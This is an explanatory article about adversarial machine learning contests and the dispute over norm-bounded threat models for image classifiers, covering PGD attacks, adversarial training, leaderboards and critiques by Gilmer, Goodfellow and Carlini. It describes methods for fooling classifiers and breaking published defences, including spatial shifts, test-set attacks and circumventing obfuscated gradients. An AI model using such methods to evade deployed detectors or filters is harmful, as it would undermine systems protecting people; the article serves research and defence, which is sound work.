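# Adversarial machine learning contests and the dispute over norm-bounded threat models

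## Small-perturbation attacks and the contests built on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone might deliberately make a learned system fail, and how to build systems that resist such attempts. Much of it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network could label a picture correctly, then give it a different label after a change too small for a person to notice. Since 2017 researchers have run contests and public leaderboards for attacking and defending such classifiers. Most scored only this kind of attack, in which the change is small by a mathematical measure of distance, and researchers still disagree about whether that was the right thing to score.

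The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In much of the literature, it means only a slightly changed copy of an input that the model handles correctly. The contests adopted this narrower definition, and much of the later dispute is about inputs that fit the broad definition but not the narrow one.

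### Threat models and norms

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error of much use to an attacker is classifying a malicious program as harmless. The attacker can rewrite as much of the file as necessary, provided that it still does its damage. Most research on images allows only a small change to a given picture, so it needs a way to measure the size of the change.

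The usual measure is an Lp norm. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the model as a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, here on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Subtracting the original list from the altered one leaves the perturbation, written δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three norms in common use. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel but none of them by much. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the root. L0 counts how many numbers changed, however large each change was. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a pixel counts once even if all three of its colours change.)

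The rules then set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make as measured in the chosen norm. An attack that starts from a given input and stays within this budget is called norm-bounded. Image files commonly store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so budgets tend to be written as fractions of 255. The standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 (about 0.031).

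The limit ε is meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, but where to set it is partly a matter of judgement. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if ε is far too large, allowing an attacker to change every pixel value by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

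### Attacking, defending and keeping score

A classifier's loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, set by training, and L the loss. The attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss the most. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random permitted change to x. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the picture's 3,072 values would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any value that is more than ε from its original value in x back within that limit, and repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method,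 needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

A small-perturbation attack such as PGD almost always succeeds against an undefended network. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) used ordinary training to produce a network that labelled 93.68% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. After 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, it labelled none correctly.

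Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each stage of training, the defender attacks the current model, then adjusts θ so that the model labels the attacked pictures correctly. In the notation above, the defender minimises over θ the average of the maximum that the attacker finds. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with seven attack steps per picture. It scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, while the same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that the defended models still lost an average of 7.59 percentage points of clean accuracy.

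The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The ideal measure would be the share on which no permitted change causes an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the ideal measure. An attack could fail because the model is robust or because the attack is poor, and the figure alone does not distinguish the two.

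How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including every parameter, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box attackers into those who can send the model inputs and observe its outputs and those who cannot. Attackers without that access can build their own model, create adversarial examples against it, and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also fool the target model. Depending on the models and the data, anywhere from a few per cent to nearly all of the examples transfer.

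Even an attacker with full knowledge can choose an ineffective attack. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool, so the failure of a standard attack doesn't show that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and they consider tests without them to be of very limited use.

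### A one-pixel shift

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image by at most 8/255. Changing every value by that amount gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is the largest possible within the budget.

Sliding the picture one pixel to the right and filling the gap at the left with black moves the edge over by one column, so the 32 pixels in that column go from white to black. All 96 of their values change by 1.0, the full range of the scale, so the L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8.

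| Change to the picture | L-infinity | L2 | L0 (values changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Picture shifted by one pixel | 1.0 | 9.8 | 96 |

A person would barely notice the shift, yet it exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of about 32. The two changes rank in the opposite order under L0, so which one counts as small depends on the norm.

The result is much the same for real photographs, which have more edges and softer ones. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, then measured each altered picture's distance from its original. None were within the norm limits.

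The omission matters because shifts can fool classifiers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried every combination from a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and kept whichever one fooled the model. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93% accuracy to 3%. A one-pixel shift is only a small part of that search, but the whole search needs no gradients, just the ability to submit images to the model and see its predictions. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that newer networks still struggle with small, realistic shifts.

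Engstrom and colleagues note that closeness in an Lp norm is sufficient, but not necessary, for two pictures to look alike. It is sufficient only when the perturbation budget is small, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives cases where even a change of small norm, such as the removal of a few important edges, greatly alters what people see. The researchers who popularised the norms already knew they were imperfect. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and Mądry and colleagues named better measures of this similarity as an important direction for future work.

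Attacks that ignore the budget go by several names. An unrestricted attack has no distance limit and usually needs only to keep the input's meaning clear to a person. A problem-space attack alters the real object, such as a working program or a printed sign, rather than just the numbers a model reads. A realistic attack respects what an attacker in a named setting could do and would want to do. These categories overlap, and a norm-bounded attack can be realistic. Someone who uploads an image file to a website controls the exact value of every pixel, as Kurakin and colleagues observe, and could use a tiny perturbation to get spam past a filter. Tampering with an object in front of a camera doesn't give an attacker that control, because angle, distance and light all change the numbers that reach the model.

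### The contests

An MIT group published work on adversarial training in 2017 and invited attacks on its own models that summer. *mnist challenge* (2017) used a classifier of handwritten digits and limited the change to any pixel to 0.3. Over the following years, contestants lowered the classifier's white-box robust accuracy from 89.62% to 88.00%, a small example of why such figures are upper bounds. The companion *cifar10 challenge* (2017) used the same format for colour photographs, with a limit of 8/255.

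In the same months, Google Brain ran a competition for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted attack programs and defence programs, which the organisers ran against each other. The L-infinity budget varied between 4/255 and 16/255, and the attackers could not query the defences.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge followed in 2018, with some of the same organisers. It set no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation, but still used the L2 norm for scoring, and a defence scored higher if attackers needed a larger change to fool it. Attackers could query each defence up to 1,000 times per picture (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*).

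RobustBench is a leaderboard that opened in 2020 and has no closing date. Its maintainers run a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on each submitted model, with CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. They also rank models on image damage not caused by an attacker. By July 2026, Bunzel had counted 186 defended models in RobustBench's four norm-bounded tracks. The most robust of those on the main CIFAR-10 track had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

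### Three claims that need separate evidence

The best-known criticism of this approach came from Gilmer and colleagues, who argued that most papers on defences studied a game with no link to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to organise the NIPS 2017 competition, co-wrote the paper. Participants in the dispute have since often conflated three independent claims.

One criticism is that the norm-bounded threat model is unrealistic. This is a claim about attackers, so whether it is true doesn't depend on the contests. Researchers can check it by studying what attackers do and testing whether a model that resists small perturbations also resists those attackers' methods. The answer may well differ between a spam filter and a car's camera.

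Another historical claim is that the contests made the norm-bounded threat model dominant. Whether this is true depends on what researchers were measuring before 2017, how much the leaderboards changed their choices afterwards, and whether the contest organisers started the trend or followed it. Even a badly unrealistic threat model can be popular for reasons other than the contests, such as being easy to write down in one line.

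The third claim, that research would have gone better without the Lp threat model, is by far the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the years since 2017 under different rules. The other two claims do not establish it, since an artificial problem can still be a good one to work on. Carlini and colleagues take roughly this view. They call the Lp threat model highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but they still think solving it is a useful exercise because, they argue, a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly also fail against realistic attacks. To establish the third claim, a critic has to show that another set of rules was available at the time and that researchers could have measured progress under it.

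## The case that the contests rewarded an artificial game

The criticism that norm-bounded research is an artificial game was first made about papers. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed work on defences and found well over fifty papers with nearly identical rules, which they called the standard rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the same source as the training data, may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the model then misclassifies it. Their criticism applies only to the many papers that described this as a security problem. They did not object to older work on spam filters and malware detectors, or to research that used small perturbations to study how neural networks generalise.

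Applying this criticism to the contests is an inference, but a small one, because the contests used the same rules. At NIPS 2017 the organisers gave each attack program a batch of images and a limit on how much it could change each pixel value, then clipped any value that exceeded the limit. A team could not have used an attack that rotated the image. Kurakin and colleagues, reporting on the competition, presented adversarial examples as a security concern and called a contest a much better simulation of real-life security than a test run by a defence's own designer. The comparison is fair in that independent teams who want to win will try harder to break a defence than its inventor will, but it doesn't address whether a real attacker would stay within the pixel limit.

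According to the same report, adversarial training tends to overfit to the region of permitted changes, a weakness the critics would emphasize. A model that resists small changes everywhere in a picture may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background, even if a person could easily recognize the picture.

### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues argued that the rules of a realistic game depend above all on what the attacker is free to submit, which they called the action space. They described five action spaces and held that anyone who studies one for security reasons should give readers at least one convincing example of it.

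The narrowest threat model allows only indistinguishable perturbations. The attacker starts from an input that someone else chose and must alter it so that a person comparing it with the original sees no difference.

A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but the attacker may change it in any way that leaves the content intact. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automated copyright detector. The stream must still show the fight, but it doesn't have to look like the original broadcast, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate strange cropping or a wide border. Pirates already make such changes, sometimes by filming a television screen.

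The other three action spaces let the attacker choose the starting point. A non-suspicious input can be anything that a person would take for real. Suppose a camera system checks for a group of people banned from a building, and guards at the door watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group can try any disguise that looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. A content-constrained input has to carry some payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email. Spammers who put the advertisement in an image compose the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. An attacker with an unconstrained action space can submit anything. For example, a thief alone with a stolen phone can try any input to its face recognition, because no person is watching.

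Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps, since an attack that nobody notices is easier to deny and keeps working for longer. But an attacker who failed with an invisible change could make a visible one or start from a different picture, both of which the standard rules forbid. The spammer in the NIPS organisers' own example, who perturbs an image file before uploading it, could use a norm-bounded attack but has no reason to keep the change within 16/255.

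Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic case for the standard rules, but that doesn't prove none exists. They described their own scenarios as rough sketches, and one, in which an innocuous-sounding recording contains commands for a voice assistant, works only if the device doesn't answer aloud. They also acknowledged that a realistic case for the standard rules might exist, and wanted researchers who found one to study it directly while continuing to study other rules.

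### Knocking over the stop sign

Defence papers sometimes gave examples of attacks, most often one in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues asked why anyone who wanted cars to crash would do this when they could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and succeeds every time because there is no sign left for the car to recognise. A subtly altered sign takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the model in the car.

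Road signs blow down in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Carmakers therefore have to build cars that stay safe when the sign detector is wrong, with or without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

An attacker could still have reason to make a subtle change, since a sign that drivers still read correctly might stay up for months, whereas a fallen one would be repaired. But the sign only needs to look unremarkable to passers-by, and a dirty or scratched sign can do that while far exceeding any perturbation limit used in the contests. The altered stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues made in 2017, often cited in this literature, were far from subtle.

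Other popular scenarios have the same defect. A driver could print a licence plate that a traffic camera misreads, but people may review the photographs, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate would work better. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if its image of the cheque doesn't match the sum, so ordinary forgery looks like the better option.

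Malware is harder for the critics to dismiss because both the attackers and the learned detectors exist. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers that defended such detectors by assuming the attacker could change only a few of the features the detector extracts from a program (an L0 limit). They thought it implausible that malware writers would accept this limit or start from a malicious program picked at random. Some viruses already encrypt their payload and randomise the code that decrypts it.

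Three years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues returned to malware in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They wrote that an attacker's program does not need to be imperceptibly similar to a harmless one, as long as it evades the detector, and that someone trying to evade a copyright detector can rotate the picture. Their advice was milder than that of Gilmer and colleagues. They said that simplified problems help drive progress, but that researchers may wish to avoid concentrating too heavily on any one of them.

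Gilmer and colleagues cited a spam filter designed by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a model of better practice. Spammers were deliberately misspelling words that triggered filters, and this filter could cope with the misspellings. A sufficiently clever attacker could still have beaten it, but it stopped something that spammers were doing at the time.

### An attack that changes nothing

Under the standard rules, an attacker can win by submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It worked against every defence they surveyed, since each made some errors on clean pictures, and many of the defences made it easier by increasing those errors. Based on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, an attacker who picks pictures at random would need about 8 attempts, on average, to find an error in the adversarially trained network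 and about 21 in the ordinary network.

How much errors on clean data help an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to get any offensive picture onto a social network can keep trying different ones and gains from every extra error the filter makes, while someone who needs to get one particular picture through gains much less. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, as a general rule, designers should assume a system becomes less secure when its error on clean data rises.

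Their co-author Ian Goodfellow rejected that rule, and the paper presents his dissent under its own heading. Goodfellow argued that accuracy on a test set of clean pictures is a poor guide to security, because those pictures may not resemble the inputs a model receives in use. The number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it reliably and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only one altered picture from each original, so its outputs are a tiny share of all possible inputs. Yet on most undefended models that picture is very likely to cause an error, and an attacker can produce it at will.

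Goodfellow wanted designers to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect an attack. If a fraction p of all inputs come from an attacker, the accuracy to expect in use is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

Goodfellow applied this to models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote lecture given that year. One defence, adversarial logit pairing, was worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. A version of adversarial training with PGD was never the best choice, whatever the share of attacks. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the break-even point is about 15%, assuming the undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong.

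The calculation addresses the rule about clean errors by showing when a defence can justify making more of them. It gives less support to the standard rules, because p includes only attackers who use the norm-bounded attack in question and excludes others, such as a burglar in a disguise. The robust accuracy in the formula is also an upper bound, as Goodfellow noted, and a better attack would raise the break-even point.

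### Handwritten digits, without the limit

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the defended model from the *mnist challenge*, which classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They dropped the challenge's limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel and required only that the digit stay readable. The test represented an attack on a filter meant to stop people from posting intimate pictures of someone they want to humiliate, where the attacker can change anything except the victim's identity.

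In one version, the attack changed only the background. A pixel counted as part of the digit if it lay within two steps, across or down, of any pixel brighter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defended model classified none of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 88.00% under the best attack in the challenge.

The other, even cruder version drew a line across the picture at a random angle and, if the model still recognised the digit, drew a different one. It required no gradients, training data or knowledge of the model, and it found an error after a median of 6 queries.

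Gilmer and colleagues called the background result unsurprising because the model had trained only on small changes. They reported no figure for an ordinary network under the same attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training made the model worse. A more awkward finding for defenders was that raising ε could not have brought this attack within the rules. The pictures with altered backgrounds were so far from their originals, in every Lp norm, that any limit large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits.

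Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also found that some changes within the budget alter the right answer, which the budget is meant to rule out. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the original within the limit. They made further examples by hand. They then asked people to label the results, and counted an alteration as successful when more than 70% agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

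They gave these pictures to a defended model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could shift it from the correct label. On the altered pictures, however, its labels matched people's only 60% of the time for the automatic set and 12% for the handmade set, the latter being close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The model had learned to ignore differences that matter, so it still gave the old digit after people could see a new one. Contest scoring would count those answers as correct, because the organisers check each answer against the label of the original picture.

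This is the strongest form of the complaint that researchers had overfitted to a toy problem, but the evidence comes from MNIST, where the permitted changes are large. At 0.3, the limit in the *mnist challenge*, the automatic method changed what people saw in 21% of cases and the manual method in 26%. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about a tenth as large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image dataset had models that resisted such large changes, and they expected the same trade-off to appear elsewhere as defences improved.

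"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" proves that building a distance measure that tracks meaning is as hard as solving the original classification task. If a measure always placed pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known one. Critics therefore can't fix the contests just by asking for a better norm, even though defenders can't claim that a norm tracks meaning.

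Gilmer and colleagues had run into a similar difficulty, since they knew of no function that could determine whether a change preserves a picture's content. In the interim, they suggested drawing up families of changes that clearly do preserve it, such as the random lines, keeping some of them out of training, and testing defences on those. They warned that this would be unlikely to hold off an intelligent attacker, but a contest could have scored defences this way instead.

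### Too weak and too strong

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm-bounded research but summarises the complaint that the attacker assumed in such research is both too weak and too strong. Critics consider the attacker too weak because real attackers face no limit on how much they can change an input, and too strong because using the whole perturbation budget requires control over the exact value of every pixel.

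Contest attackers were more restricted than real ones in one way and less restricted in another. A vandal can cover half of a stop sign, which no contest budget would permit, but can't set exact pixel values the way every contest attacker could.

The attacker's knowledge is a separate issue. The NIPS organisers barred queries to the defences, and the Adversarial Vision Challenge limited their number. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that a social network might ban an account after its first offensive upload, which would make such limits plausible. In this respect, the two contests were more realistic than many papers of the time.

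*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) applies the "too strong" objection to the RobustBench leaderboard. It reports that RobustBench's standard attack, at 8/255, alters pictures so much that even simple detection programs catch almost all of them, and concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a good argument against using the leaderboard to predict how often real attacks would succeed, but a weaker one for relying on detectors. AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and Kurakin and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who knows about a detector can fool it and the classifier together.

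Mangal and colleagues' main reply is that any model used where security matters must at least resist small changes to its input, however limited the imagined attacker. The strength of that reply depends on evidence about how defended models perform against other attacks.

### Goodfellow's other reply

Goodfellow's disagreement with Gilmer and the other authors was fairly narrow. In the keynote, Goodfellow had already called the norm-bounded contest between attacker and defender a toy game and said that it was "not a current, applied security problem". Goodfellow was an organiser of the NIPS competition, whose report earlier the same year had referred to simulating real-life security. Goodfellow defended the game as basic research and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, because the problem was clear and difficult and the results were easy to score. Goodfellow also said that one of the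 best things anyone could do for the field would be to find a practical way to measure performance in more realistic conditions.

A footnote in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues records the same view, that work on small perturbations can reveal basic facts about neural networks that may later be useful for security. The other authors suggested that researchers could present such work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the claim about security. All five authors could agree that the usual security argument for the standard rules was weak. The remaining dispute was over how much the toy problem had taught anyone. Gilmer and colleagues thought that its best solutions came from training directly on the score and seemed not to carry over to other kinds of attack.

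The reply that robustness work is basic research has persisted. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) maintains that such research mainly seeks fundamental insights for the long term, and that protecting real systems immediately is a lesser aim. This defence is legitimate, but a contest run as basic research has to produce some insight, and it can't also cite its leaderboard as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

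By 2022 Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many published defences, was openly impatient with the field. The slides for Carlini's talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* separate three possible research goals: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Image generators had gone from crude pictures in 2014 to a corgi cycling through Times Square in 2022, while work on adversarial examples looked much as it had in 2013, and undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences. On one slide Carlini asked, "Who even is the adversary here?" Carlini still saw a chance for progress in practical attacks, and called for more work on attacking and defending systems that people use.

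In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole after a small perturbation. Carlini said that nobody is going to do this and that it isn't a real threat, although it points to something fundamental about how these models behave. More than nine thousand papers in ten years had made very limited progress on the problem. That lack of progress is as consistent with a hard problem as with an artificial one, and Carlini allowed that defending against an attacker with full access to the model and control of every pixel may have been too much to ask.

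Carlini and Tramèr have since moved somewhat closer to Goodfellow's view. In *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, they and their co-authors accept two good reasons for this kind of research, addressing real security problems and advancing scientific understanding. For scientific understanding they favour narrow, formal problems, such as Lp-bounded perturbations, which provided a concrete framework. But they ask authors to state which reason they have and reviewers to judge the work accordingly. The NIPS 2017 organisers had given both reasons, describing their competition as a way to accelerate research and as a better simulation of real-life security. The objection about the stop sign applies only to the second description.

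## The case that research needed narrow, exact rules

A contest meant to speed up research can have unrealistic rules, as long as those rules let one team prove another wrong. Defenders of the norm-bounded contests build their case on this point. In their view, a claim of robustness means nothing until its authors say which attacks it covers, and a distance limit is the simplest way to say so. Their weakest claim is that a model that fails within such a limit would also fail against a real attacker.

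### Claims that someone can refute

Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, a claim that a classifier is robust is either false or impossible to refute. An attacker with no restrictions could overwrite the network's parameters, tamper with the program that loads the pictures, or swap the picture for one of something else, and no classifier can withstand that. If the team making the claim replies that it meant only reasonable attacks, it can call any successful attack unreasonable. Researchers who study attacks on language models have since made the same argument.

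The argument also applies to work with no security purpose. Some researchers attack a model to find rare failures that could also happen by accident. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one. Others want to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. In both cases, a result means little unless readers know what the attacker was allowed to change.

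The same guidelines bind the attacker. If a team claims its defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack breaks the defence only if it stays within that limit. Someone who fools the model with another kind of change, even one of less than 0.1 in L-infinity, has done useful research and may have shown that the defence is of little practical use, but hasn't refuted the team's claim. A team can therefore protect itself by claiming very little, but when an attack succeeds within the limit, it can't reply that the attacker cheated.

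### Labels without labellers

Every attack produces new pictures, and the organisers need the correct label for each one. Asking people to label them is slow and expensive. In the 2018 keynote, Goodfellow described the usual shortcut of assuming that every picture within ε of a labelled picture has the same label. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, so one human label covers as many as 17^3072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

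According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy intended this as a toy problem when they introduced the measure in 2014. It would be easy to score, and they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow has since called it a common misconception that ε should be small so that people won't notice the change. In his view, researchers would ideally test a model on every possible picture, so ε should be as large as it can be without changing the picture's class. On this account, the limit marks how far from a known picture researchers can trust the label, and has nothing to do with how real attackers behave.

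One way to choose between norms is to check whether a noisy copy of a digit is closer to the original than any picture of a different digit. Goodfellow tried this on MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 readable but moved it an L2 distance of 4.8, while the closest 4 and 9 were only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit loose enough to permit the noise would therefore let an attacker turn that 4 into a 9. Under L-infinity, the order was right, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76. L-infinity limits the change to each pixel, so an attacker can't concentrate the change in the few pixels needed to erase or draw a stroke. Goodfellow recommended it only for recognising objects in pictures, not for tasks such as malware detection.

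Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method, perhaps a Bayesian neural network (one that keeps track of its own uncertainty), would do well both inside the limit and on pictures outside it, where performance couldn't easily be measured. The score inside the limit could test this only if the method hadn't been trained to improve that score, just as an exam is informative only if the pupil hasn't seen the questions. By 2018 the best defences were trained to improve the score and failed outside the limit, which Goodfellow called disappointing. In the keynote, Goodfellow recommended looking for less direct methods, such as training on slightly softened labels, and adding new attack models and messier real problems alongside the toy one.

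### What a failure within the limit proves

Carlini and colleagues defend the norm-bounded threat model by arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attacks too. RobustBench's maintainers likewise call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient".

The logic is easy to write down. Let B be all the pictures within the budget and A all the pictures that a real attacker could submit. If A contains the whole of B, then

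robust accuracy over A ≤ robust accuracy over B

because any picture in B that fools the model is also available to the real attacker. Nobody disputes the inequality. What matters is whether A really does contain B.

Someone who uploads image files can produce any picture in B, but someone with a printed sign can't produce most of them. A model could fail on those and never fail against the attacker with the sign. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that most of this research assumes, often without saying so, that attackers directly control the model's input, and that they may lack this control in areas such as malware detection. For attackers without it, "almost certainly" is a prediction about how models behave and needs its own evidence.

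Mangal and colleagues point to successful physical attacks, including glasses and T-shirts that fooled face recognition and patches that made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But nearly all ordinary networks also fail against small perturbations, so these examples can't show that this weakness makes the physical attacks succeed.

Even where A contains B, robust accuracy over B is only an upper bound on robust accuracy over A. A model with 75% robust accuracy over B might have 10% over A, while another with 60% over B has 40% over A. A low score over B can therefore rule a model out, but a high score gives no reason to expect that the leader of a norm-bounded table would also lead against real attackers.

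The order of models on a leaderboard can change when only the budget increases, even though the larger budget permits every picture the smaller one did. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured defended models across a range of budgets. In L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied, partly because many of the 20 had been trained against a different norm. In L-infinity, the norm of the main leaderboard, they observed only one pair of models, both trained on ImageNet, that swapped places above the standard budget. The leaderboard order is therefore fairly stable under larger versions of the same attack, but defenders of narrow rules need much more than that.

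### When the right answer changes

The inequality also assumes that every label in B is correct. This can be false, as it was when Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them differently. They call such alterations invariance attacks because they exploit a model's failure to change its answer when it should.

Defended models did worse on these pictures than an undefended one. The automatic attack successfully altered 21 digits at a limit of 0.3. The undefended network matched people's labels on a third of them, and the adversarially trained network matched on none. Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse, but even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one. The pattern was similar under L0, where changing about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels changed people's answer in 55 of 100 cases. In those cases, the undefended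 network matched people's labels 80% of the time, and a network built to resist L0 changes did so 38% of the time.

If a change within the limit alters the correct answer for a picture, a model that changes its answer is right, but a contest would record it as broken. Such a failure doesn't count against the model in this setting or any wider one.

Goodfellow's measurements show that a large enough limit makes the rules contradictory. The closest 4 and 9 were 0.76 apart in L-infinity, so the picture halfway between them is 0.38 from each. With a limit of 0.4, the scoring requires a model to label that picture both a 4 and a 9. This contradiction disappears at 0.3, the limit in the MIT group's challenge, but the 21 altered digits show that 0.3 was still too large for some pictures.

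Tramèr and colleagues added data augmentation as a partial remedy, also training networks on shifted and rotated digits. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network. The result casts more doubt on particular budgets than on budgets in general, since a smaller ε produces fewer wrong labels. However, a smaller ε also leaves fewer pictures to test on, which defeats part of the purpose of having a limit.

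### About twenty broken defences

Whatever their flaws, the rules let researchers expose false claims. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported resistance to white-box attackers, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they denied the attacker a useful gradient without making the model's mistakes rarer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the threat model each paper had stated.

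One type of defence cleaned each picture before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Because the cleaned picture looked much like the original, the attackers could run the cleaning step normally to get the model's answer, then compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. This gradient was slightly wrong, but it still led to an adversarial example after enough iterations. Against defences that randomly altered the picture before classifying it, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Four of the seven defences ended with an accuracy of 0%, although the attackers tested some of them without their original adversarial training. The two other defences, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both used adversarial training.

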